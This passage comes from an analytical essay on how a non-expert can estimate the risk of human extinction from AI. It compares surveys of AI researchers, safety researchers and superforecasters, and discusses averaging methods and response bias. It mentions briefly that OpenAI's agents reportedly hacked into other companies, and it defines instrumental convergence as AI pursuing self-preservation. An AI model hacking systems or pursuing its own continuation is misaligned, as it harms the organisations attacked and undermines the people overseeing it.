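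Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody knows what a delay would do. They think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. But this is also a guess about extinction, and one reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of it when forecasts are so unreliable. Their political argument doesn't depend on this guess. They hold that when reasonable people can reject a contested belief, governments shouldn't use it to justify restricting anyone's freedom. Somebody who privately put the risk at 10 percent could accept this principle and oppose the same restrictions.

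If nobody can justify a probability of AI extinction, then one in ten thousand is as unjustified as 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know that the risk is tiny, and they say that governments should do something about it. But they compare a forecast of AI extinction to a forecast that aliens will land, which most people already think very unlikely, and they say that even the generalists' low figures may be vast overestimates. A reader could easily conclude that they had shown the risk to be negligible.

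A modest person still needs some opinion about the risk to decide which policies to support. The argument gives them good reason to hold that opinion tentatively, perhaps as a range from well below 1 percent to 10 percent or more, and to favour policies that make sense across that range. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked whether the policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Someone who has no idea how large the risk is should want policies that help in either case.

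### Powerful AI and slow institutions

By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were emphasising more how society should adapt to powerful AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.

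Kapoor and colleagues sort opinion by whether people take seriously AI's potential and the obstacles between a capable system and its effects on the world. They use the term "technological determinists" for people who see the potential but ignore the obstacles, and who expect superintelligence to transform society on its own. Kapoor and colleagues say that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics hold this view. People with the opposite outlook treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

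Medicine shows how the three outlooks differ. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone with the opposite outlook replies that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but ask how regulators and researchers could make drug testing faster.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, an assumption behind many forecasts of explosive progress. They think AI is improving much faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at open-ended ones. In their first tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so if they are wrong, they could find out in time for it to matter.

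This position requires less immodesty than LeCun's. Someone who holds it can believe AI researchers about what their systems will be able to do, but doubt that those researchers know much about how hospitals, courts and armies will respond. This fits Lewis's suggestion to defer to different specialists on different parts of a question.

But slow institutions mainly protect people from harms that depend on institutions adopting AI. OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies without anyone having adopted them, and a terrorist could use AI without a regulator's approval. Competition could also weaken the obstacles to adoption. Tegmark told Griffiths that companies that keep human workers and managers will lose to those that replace them with AI, and that armies led by human generals will lose to armies led by AI.

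Kapoor and colleagues have a partial answer. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't rely on alignment alone or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They want society to become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, people may have more time to prepare and more ways to limit the damage. This would lower the risk of extinction, but they have not shown that it would become negligible.

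### Who has to explain whom

Some skeptics accept that they have to explain why many experts disagree with them. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, begins with how many people in the AI industry believe AI could pose an existential risk. The 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues suggests that many AI researchers worry more about other harms, so people concerned about extinction also have to explain why some experts disagree with them.

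Researchers can worry more about other harms and still think extinction is a real possibility. Byrnes imagines that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people within 20 years, and is certain to worsen inequality and erode democratic norms within one year. A researcher could believe both and still worry more about inequality, because it is certain and close. People concerned about extinction therefore don't have to show that researchers who rank other harms higher are mistaken about extinction, since many of those researchers may agree that the risk is a few percent.

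LeCun's and Jordan's views are harder to explain because both men reject the danger itself. Byrnes felt strongly that anyone who put the risk below 1 percent over the next century had not thought about it carefully enough. That plausibly explained why many researchers were calm in 2015, when few had considered the question, but it does not explain LeCun's calm well, since he has debated the subject in public and told Griffiths that he was one of the people who had thought about it for a long time. His rejection is better evidence of safety than his colleagues' silence was in 2015, and someone who puts the risk at 50 percent needs to say where LeCun's reasoning fails.

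Someone who puts the extinction risk from AI at 5 percent has much less to explain than LeCun does. They think he is probably right that AI will not wipe out humanity, and disagree only with his certainty.

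## What probability a modest person can take from surveys of AI researchers

ESPAI is largely why the 5 percent figure comes up so often. Katja Grace and her colleagues ran the survey again in October 2023, less than five months after the Statement on AI Risk. At least half of the AI researchers who answered its main question about extinction put the risk at 5 percent or more. A modest person seems to need a number like this from the people who build AI, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Anyone who defers to these researchers still has to work out how to get one credence from more than a thousand answers.

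### The 2023 survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues set out to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, and found working email addresses for 18,459 people. They described the topic only vaguely and offered $50 for taking part, because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. Of the people they contacted, 2,778 (15 percent) replied.

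Nearly all respondents answered two questions about catastrophe. One, repeated from earlier waves, asked about five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist at some point. The other asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of this second question. The three groups therefore contained the same sorts of people, so any difference between their answers must be due to wording or chance.

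| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

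Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave the catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance. But 68 percent of all respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

The warnings of 2023 seem to have changed the field's estimates very little. The median answer to the main question was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed. But on the question with five outcomes, which more people answered, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14 to 9 percent. Over the same year, respondents came to expect much faster progress in AI, and their combined forecast for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.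 Someone who became more worried in 2023 because Hinton and Bengio had spoken out was deferring to those two and their fellow signatories, since the rest of the field had given no new reason to worry.

Grace's team ran a fourth wave in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon" in her FAQ for AI Impacts. A study from November 2026 still used the 2023 answers to represent human opinion, so a modest person has to rely on answers that are three years old.

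### Which catastrophe, and by when

The survey's 5 percent figure covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, though people often quote it as the chance of extinction alone. Grace accepts that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some of them wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small share. A person who wants the probability that everyone dies should therefore go below 5 percent, though the survey doesn't show how far. Someone who also counts a permanent loss of human control can use the figure unchanged.

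The answers are also inconsistent with each other. Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median of 10 percent, while the group asked the general question gave 5 percent. The same thing happened in 2022, and the gap between the 2023 means is larger than chance would usually produce. Perhaps the phrase "human inability to control" made respondents picture a specific way for things to go wrong.

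Two answers from the same people showed a bigger discrepancy. Their mean answer across the three direct versions was about 16.6 percent, but when they divided 100 percent among five outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" only 9 percent. The second figure should have been higher, because that category includes extinction and arguably much else, and because respondents were assuming very powerful AI. Having to leave room for four other outcomes probably held it down. Respondents' numbers can evidently change by a factor of about two for reasons unrelated to AI.

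The 100-year limit made little difference to the answers. The median stayed at 5 percent, and the mean was less than two points lower, which could be chance. Respondents may have thought that if AI is going to destroy humanity it will do so this century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. Grace's team didn't ask about a period as short as a decade, so a modest person can't use the survey to check Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years.

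### Which average to use

On the main question, the mean is more than three times the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Because the answers are so spread out, the probability a modest person takes from the survey depends as much on the method of averaging as on what the researchers believe.

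Suppose five researchers put the risk at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. The median is 5 percent, and the arithmetic mean is about 13 percent. A third method averages the log odds. The five answers correspond to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Averaging the logarithms of these odds and converting back gives odds of about 1 to 28, or 3.5 percent.

The methods also react differently when one researcher becomes more extreme:

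| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes one in a million | Highest answer becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Average of log odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

The mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the five researchers has the correct probability but has no idea which. That person gives each researcher a one in five chance of being right, so their own credence is the average of the five answers. Oliver, the outsider in Lewis's oak example, is in a similar position. But three quarters of the mean in this example comes from the one researcher who answered 50 percent. Careless answers also distort the mean, mostly upward. Typing 50 instead of 5 raises it by nine points, while typing 0.5 lowers it by less than one.

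Mistakes like these hardly affect the median of a large survey. Grace adds that many people who entered 0 or 1 percent may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent, and that this makes no difference to the median either. But the median doesn't reflect how far apart the answers are. If 51 researchers say 0.1 percent and 49 say 50 percent, the median is 0.1 percent, and a person who adopts it gives no weight to almost half of the experts.

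Averaging log odds gives low answers as much weight as high ones. A researcher who says 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent is claiming to know a good deal more, and in log odds that gap is about as wide as the one between 10 and 50 percent. Suppose all five researchers then learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Averaging their log odds gives the same result whether the doubling is applied before or after their answers are combined, and there is no good reason why the order should matter. With the arithmetic mean, the result is 19 percent if the doubling is applied to each answer first and 23 percent if it is applied to the mean.

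If even one respondent answers 0 percent, averaging log odds gives a probability of zero, whatever everyone else answers. Kauk's figures imply that at least one respondent in twenty answered 0 or something very close to it. Using log odds on the real survey therefore requires replacing the zeros with some small number, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen.

The choice of method would hardly have mattered for Lewis's oak. The mean of Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.4 is 0.60, and averaging their log odds gives 0.62. The methods give noticeably different results when some of the answers are close to zero, as they are here.

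A modest person should choose between the mean and the median according to why they think the researchers disagree. LeCun and Hinton have different theories of what AI will become, and if one of them is right, the mean is appropriate. If most respondents were making rough guesses from the same information, the extreme answers are mostly noise and the median is better. Each explanation probably fits some respondents, so a modest person could defend any starting point between about 5 and 16 percent.

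### The 85 percent who didn't reply

If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the survey results overstate how worried the field is. A small bias of this kind would be enough to change the median. On the question with five outcomes, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If only 48 percent of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone Grace's team contacted would be below 5 percent. A ten-point gap between people who answer a survey and people who ignore it wouldn't be surprising.

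Even a large difference between the people who replied and those who didn't would not make the risk look negligible. If those who didn't reply were on average half as worried, the mean answer to the main question would fall from 16.2 to about 9 percent. If they would all have answered zero, which nobody believes, the mean would still be 2.4 percent.

Grace gives several reasons in her FAQ for thinking that the real bias is much smaller. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have based their decision to take part on their views about extinction. Only about 15 percent of those who saw any questions left after looking at the first pages. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey, so few can have quit because it mentioned extinction.

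People who work on AI safety were probably keener to reply, but only 10.3 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of these were safety researchers and gave the highest answers, removing them would move the median down to roughly the current 45th percentile, which by Grace's figures is still 5 percent.

Other differences in who replied partly cancel out. Women were about two thirds as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but their median probability of extinction was 10 percent, so hearing from more of them would have raised the result. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025),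 reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

These checks can't rule out every bias. A researcher who finds talk of extinction silly might recognise Grace's name and delete the email. In 2024 her team asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Twelve replied, and two said they wanted to avoid helping the cause of slowing AI down or drawing attention away from present harms. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations prove little, but they show that such people exist. A person could reasonably subtract a few points from the mean to account for them, but it would be unreasonable to dismiss the whole survey because of its response rate, since the missing people couldn't arithmetically change the result that much.

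### Whether 5 percent means 5 percent

Few AI researchers have practice estimating the probability of rare events. They may write 5 percent when they mean only that something is unlikely, and a better-calibrated person with the same view might say one in ten thousand.

An experiment by Ezra Karger and others is some evidence for this worry. They asked members of the public with college degrees about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. Some first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. If the same change lowered AI researchers' answers by as much, 5 percent would become about 1 in 20 million.

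Grace replies that a person who believes the chance is one in a million, and who thinks in whole percentages, would write 0 or 1. Grace is right that rounding alone can't produce a 5, but many respondents may have had no figure in mind until someone asked for one. They would then have picked a number that sounded suitably small, such as 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, even though a 5% chance is far higher than the chance of being struck by lightning.

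Her next point is more persuasive. For each direct question about extinction, more than 40 percent of respondents gave an answer of 10 percent or higher. If 5 percent meant "practically zero", it would be hard to say what these people meant by 10, 30 or 50. They seem to have used the scale to express differences of opinion.

She also notes that, as far as she knows, Karger's result has been found only once, and that the lower numbers aren't necessarily more accurate. The lightning example might have pushed answers too low, just as a percentage scale might push them too high. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other small risks, give slightly higher answers than the rest.

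Nobody has tried the lightning version of the question on AI researchers, so none of this shows how they would respond to it. Grace's team could easily find out by giving it to a random tenth of respondents in the next survey. Until then, a modest person should take seriously the possibility that the percentages are far too high.

If the wording of a question pushes everybody's answers in the same direction, a large sample doesn't help, because averaging 1,321 answers can't remove an error they all share.

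### The researchers who had hardly thought about it

Grace's team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest choices were "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little", for people who had talked about it a few times. Respondents who chose either of these gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as all respondents.

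This is an excellent reply to the charge of bias, because people who can't remember thinking about a danger didn't spend fifteen minutes on a survey out of fear of it.

Lewis compared the expert to an atomic clock, but a researcher who has never considered what smarter-than-human machines would do to society can't have reached an estimate of 5 percent by studying the question. This is rather worrying for someone who wants to defer to AI researchers, because many thoughtful people outside AI might give a similar figure for any disaster that sounded possible and that they couldn't rule out.

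Still, an expert's unprepared answer is some evidence. Electrical engineers would say the probability that microwave ovens will wipe out humanity is zero, even if they had never thought about it before, because they know how the ovens work. AI researchers know how AI systems work, and most did not say zero. A layperson can conclude that ordinary technical knowledge of AI doesn't include any obvious reason why it could never be that dangerous. That supports taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't support choosing 5 percent over 1 or 15.

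One could instead defer only to the respondents who had thought about the matter "a lot" or "a great deal", whose median was 9 percent. If reflection improves judgement, this is the better number. But people also reflect more on things that frighten them, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the two explanations. That would require having researchers who had never considered the question study the arguments on both sides, then seeing which way their answers moved.

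### Why so few researchers name extinction as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports another large survey, which seems at first to contradict all this. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and asked them an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered it, 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

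Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, takes this as evidence that researchers are not very concerned about extinction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she calls the results "a clear corrective to the media hype". She also mentions that others worried about keeping advanced AI under control, which the team counted separately, as "alignment and control", at 4 percent. Adding the categories for disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12 percent. That would make such worries about as common as worries about malicious use, though around nine in ten researchers still named something else.

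This survey also has weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of the people they invited. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), a news report on the first release of the results, pointed out that the team collected the responses before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. ESPAI's 2023 answers also predate these models.

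But the two results don't conflict, because the teams asked different questions. As Byrnes showed by comparing extinction with inequality, a researcher can worry most about one harm and still think another is a real possibility.

ESPAI shows both patterns. Grace's team asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent thought the same of worsening inequality. The London team recorded much the same worries, and the typical ESPAI respondent also gave extinction a 5 percent chance.

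The combination is still odd, because if the two surveys describe the same population, at least two thirds of the researchers who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more would name a different worry first. Some of them may think that extinction is far off, or that they can do nothing about it. Others may never have believed their estimate the way they believe misinformation is a problem. People can write down a number because somebody asked for it without it affecting what they worry about. This is a fair reason to treat ESPAI's probabilities as shallow opinions, and it fits the evidence from the respondents who had barely thought about the subject.

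O'Donovan and colleagues go further, arguing that asking researchers to forecast extinction treats them as having special access to the future and conceals how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The first criticism is largely right, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, have no known skill at forecasting. The second is weaker, since the spread of opinion is among ESPAI's clearest findings. The London results don't support the team's advice that policymakers should work on present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks", because researchers' main worries are little evidence of the size of a danger they weren't asked to estimate.

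### A majority for slowing down, and the opinion of chatbots

Researchers' views on policy may have moved further by late 2026 than their estimates had in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, Grace's team asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

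The comparison suggests growing unease, but the questions differ too much to measure it. Preferring somewhat slower progress is a milder position than wanting to stop. As with ESPAI, how much weight to give the new figure depends on how the organisers found their respondents, because people who want AI to slow down have a motive to say so.

Even if a representative survey found that most AI researchers favored slowing down, it would not show how likely they think extinction is. One researcher may think a 2 percent chance of extinction is enough to justify a delay, and another may want one because of unemployment or cyberattacks. A modest person can use the result when deciding which policies to support, but it should have little effect on their credence in extinction.

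In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's main question, word for word. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures.

Counting this as 241 further opinions would be a mistake. Language models learn from text written by people, probably including reports of the survey itself, and 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. A person who has already taken account of the researchers' answers would mostly be counting them again by adding the models' answers. As a better test, Kauk suggests checking whether models give similar figures when developers leave published estimates out of their training data.

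The study is more useful as a warning that people could easily mistake a chatbot's answer for the settled view of experts. Anyone who asks a chatbot how likely AI is to cause extinction will probably get a figure near 10 percent, whichever chatbot they use, but human answers to the same question ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

### Arriving at a number

Suppose a modest person starts with the mean of 16.2 percent, since any of the respondents might be right. She assumes that researchers who didn't reply are half as worried, which lowers her estimate to about 9.3 percent. She then gives a 50 percent chance that the wording inflated everyone's answers a hundredfold, which would make the true figure about 0.093 percent. Averaging the two figures gives her about 4.7 percent.

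That is close to the published median, but only by coincidence, and other reasonable assumptions would give 2 or 10 percent. Getting outside that range is harder. To go below 1 percent, she would have to be about 90 percent sure that the answers were a hundred times too high. No question in the 2023 survey produced a mean as high as 20 percent, so someone who puts the risk above that and still claims to be deferring must have in mind a narrower group of experts than AI researchers in general.

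## Which group of experts to defer to

AI safety researchers are the obvious narrower group to defer to. They have studied the risk of extinction from AI for longer than anyone else, and their estimates of it are much higher than those of AI researchers in general. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, give much lower estimates. A modest person can therefore defend almost any figure between about 0.4 and 25 percent by choosing whom to defer to.

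### The candidates

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent, but one respondent answered 2 percent and another 96 percent.

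In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25 percent, and nobody answered less than 5 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, explained their reasoning, and revised their numbers after discussing them in teams. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent.

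The institute also runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The paper's co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Many of the panel's forecasts can be checked within a few years, such as those about how much electricity AI uses.

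In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill more than 10 percent of people by 2100. The median expert said 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

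| Group and year | Outcome | By | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors (ESPAI, 2023) | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 1,321 | 5% |
| Safety researchers (2021) | Future drastically less valuable because AI did not do what its deployers intended | No date | 44 | 30% |
| Safety leaders (summit, 2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 59 | 25% |
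| AI experts (tournament, 2022) | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 29 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (tournament, 2022) | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 88 | 0.38% |
| AI experts (tournament, 2022) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 30 | 12% |
| Superforecasters (tournament, 2022) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 88 | 2.13% |
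| Expert panel (2026) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Panel of 339 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Several of these outcomes differ greatly. One of Bensinger's respondents pointed out that a great future could still be drastically worse than the best one possible. The summit's organisers didn't mention AI in their question, so attendees could also count nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. In the tournament, extinction meant almost everyone died, so a future in which billions of people lived on under AI control did not count.

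The tournament and the 2026 panel used nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. The tournament's AI experts put its probability at 12 percent in 2022. AI then advanced faster than they expected, yet the panel gave a lower probability even for the rapid scenario. The most likely explanation is that different sorts of people took part.

Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, as did a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that experts who volunteer to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept the case for AI risk.

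### What each group knows

Machine-learning authors have the technical knowledge, but many of those who answered ESPAI had hardly thought about extinction, and few have practice at forecasting.

Safety researchers have thought a great deal about AI extinction risk, but most of them chose the field because they were already worried. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists read the arguments for AI risk, and the 50 who find them most alarming take jobs in AI safety. A survey of those 50 would produce a high estimate of the risk whether or not the danger was real, so an outsider would learn more from the other 950.

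Lewis has the same problem with belief in God. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on the arguments, believe in God. Lewis largely discounts the specialists' view because believers are more likely to choose that specialty.

People can also enter a field because they noticed something others missed. Specialists in a disease may take it more seriously than other doctors, and hardly anyone discounts their opinion for that reason. But those specialists see patients, so they would notice if the disease were harmless. Safety researchers can test whether a particular model misbehaves, but they have no comparable way to find out whether they are wrong about extinction.

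Worried people also seem to overestimate how worried others are. Before his survey, Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from too little technical safety research above 10 percent. Of those who replied, 58 percent did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' forecasts (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). A modest person who learns what experts think from worried friends will probably arrive at too high an estimate.

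The evidence of good judgement is strongest for superforecasters, because they have made many predictions that others could check. They are also less likely than specialists to depend on one field's assumptions. But their record comes mostly from questions about politics and economics that resolve within about two years, and nobody knows whether the same skill extends to forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology over eighty years.

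The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it paid participants partly for predicting what the other participants would say. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median for AI extinction was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for AI experts, though only five experts were in that group. Hadshar says this would justify giving lower estimates more weight if people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the future. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, whom many of them may already have known.

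The superforecasters' low figure also partly reflects how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. Some teams argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI might make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing something else. When the institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. Citing the superforecasters as a reason to ignore AI therefore conflicts with their own funding priorities.

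### What the accuracy check found

By the summer of 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. For each of four tests of AI, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result that occurred:

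| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the right picture of AI progress would favour the experts by slightly less than 3 to 1 after a single typical result. If the four results were independent, the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

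The experts' advantage may also come from a general tendency to expect fast progress. This tendency made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

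The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. Short-run accuracy therefore gives a modest person little reason to prefer either group's figure for extinction.

The superforecasters' extinction estimate might still have been too low because they underestimated how quickly AI would advance. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the risk assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. Underestimating AI's speed could therefore explain much of why the superforecasters' figure was so low, but the experts' figure was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI.

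By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Over the previous nine months, they had raised their estimate of AI's importance to society about twice as much as experts had. In the later survey about major risks, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62 percent. Someone who discounted superforecasters in 2025 for underestimating AI has less reason to do so now.

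### Whether skeptics know less about AI safety

If people doubt the risk because they haven't studied it, a modest person should give more weight to those who have. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several AI safety concepts. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue goals such as self-preservation whatever else they want. About 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

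The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts also worried least. One such concept was "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the experts who knew it fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

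This may be true, but the evidence is weak. The strongest correlation between familiarity and these beliefs was 0.3, so familiarity accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in answers. Familiarity was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most respondents thought they should, including many who didn't know the terms.

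Field's sample also included about ten safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship he belonged to, who knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. They alone could have produced much of the 0.23 correlation Field found between familiarity with instrumental convergence and answers on whether people overstate the catastrophic risks. Their answers to that question differed from the others' by about one and a half standard deviations. If their familiarity differed by as much, that would create a correlation of about 0.2 even if knowledge made no difference among the other hundred people.

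As with ESPAI's more reflective respondents, worry may have come before study. In an essay quoted in Noosphere89's *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell describes how this could mislead a whole community. People who find the first argument for an unusual claim unconvincing usually stop reading. Those who accept it go on to the second, and so on. Eventually, most of the people who know all the arguments believe them.

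Suppose the case for AI risk has five steps, and 80 percent of people find each step plausible. Out of 1,000 people, 800 accept the first step, 640 also accept the second, and about 328 accept all five. Those 328 will notice that almost everybody who has studied the whole case agrees with it, and that each skeptic rejects a step that four out of five people accept, so every objection looks odd to them. Yet two thirds of the original group rejected the case, and if each step has an independent 80 percent chance of being true, there is only a 33 percent chance that all five are.

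This filter would operate whether the case was good or bad, so it doesn't show that the believers are wrong. One reader told Noosphere89 that reading critics had made them more worried, because the critics didn't seem to understand the main points. Checking whether critics understand the main points is sensible, and a person can do it without joining the believers. But the 328 would also tend to find the critics' objections weak, so a believer's impression of those objections is limited evidence.

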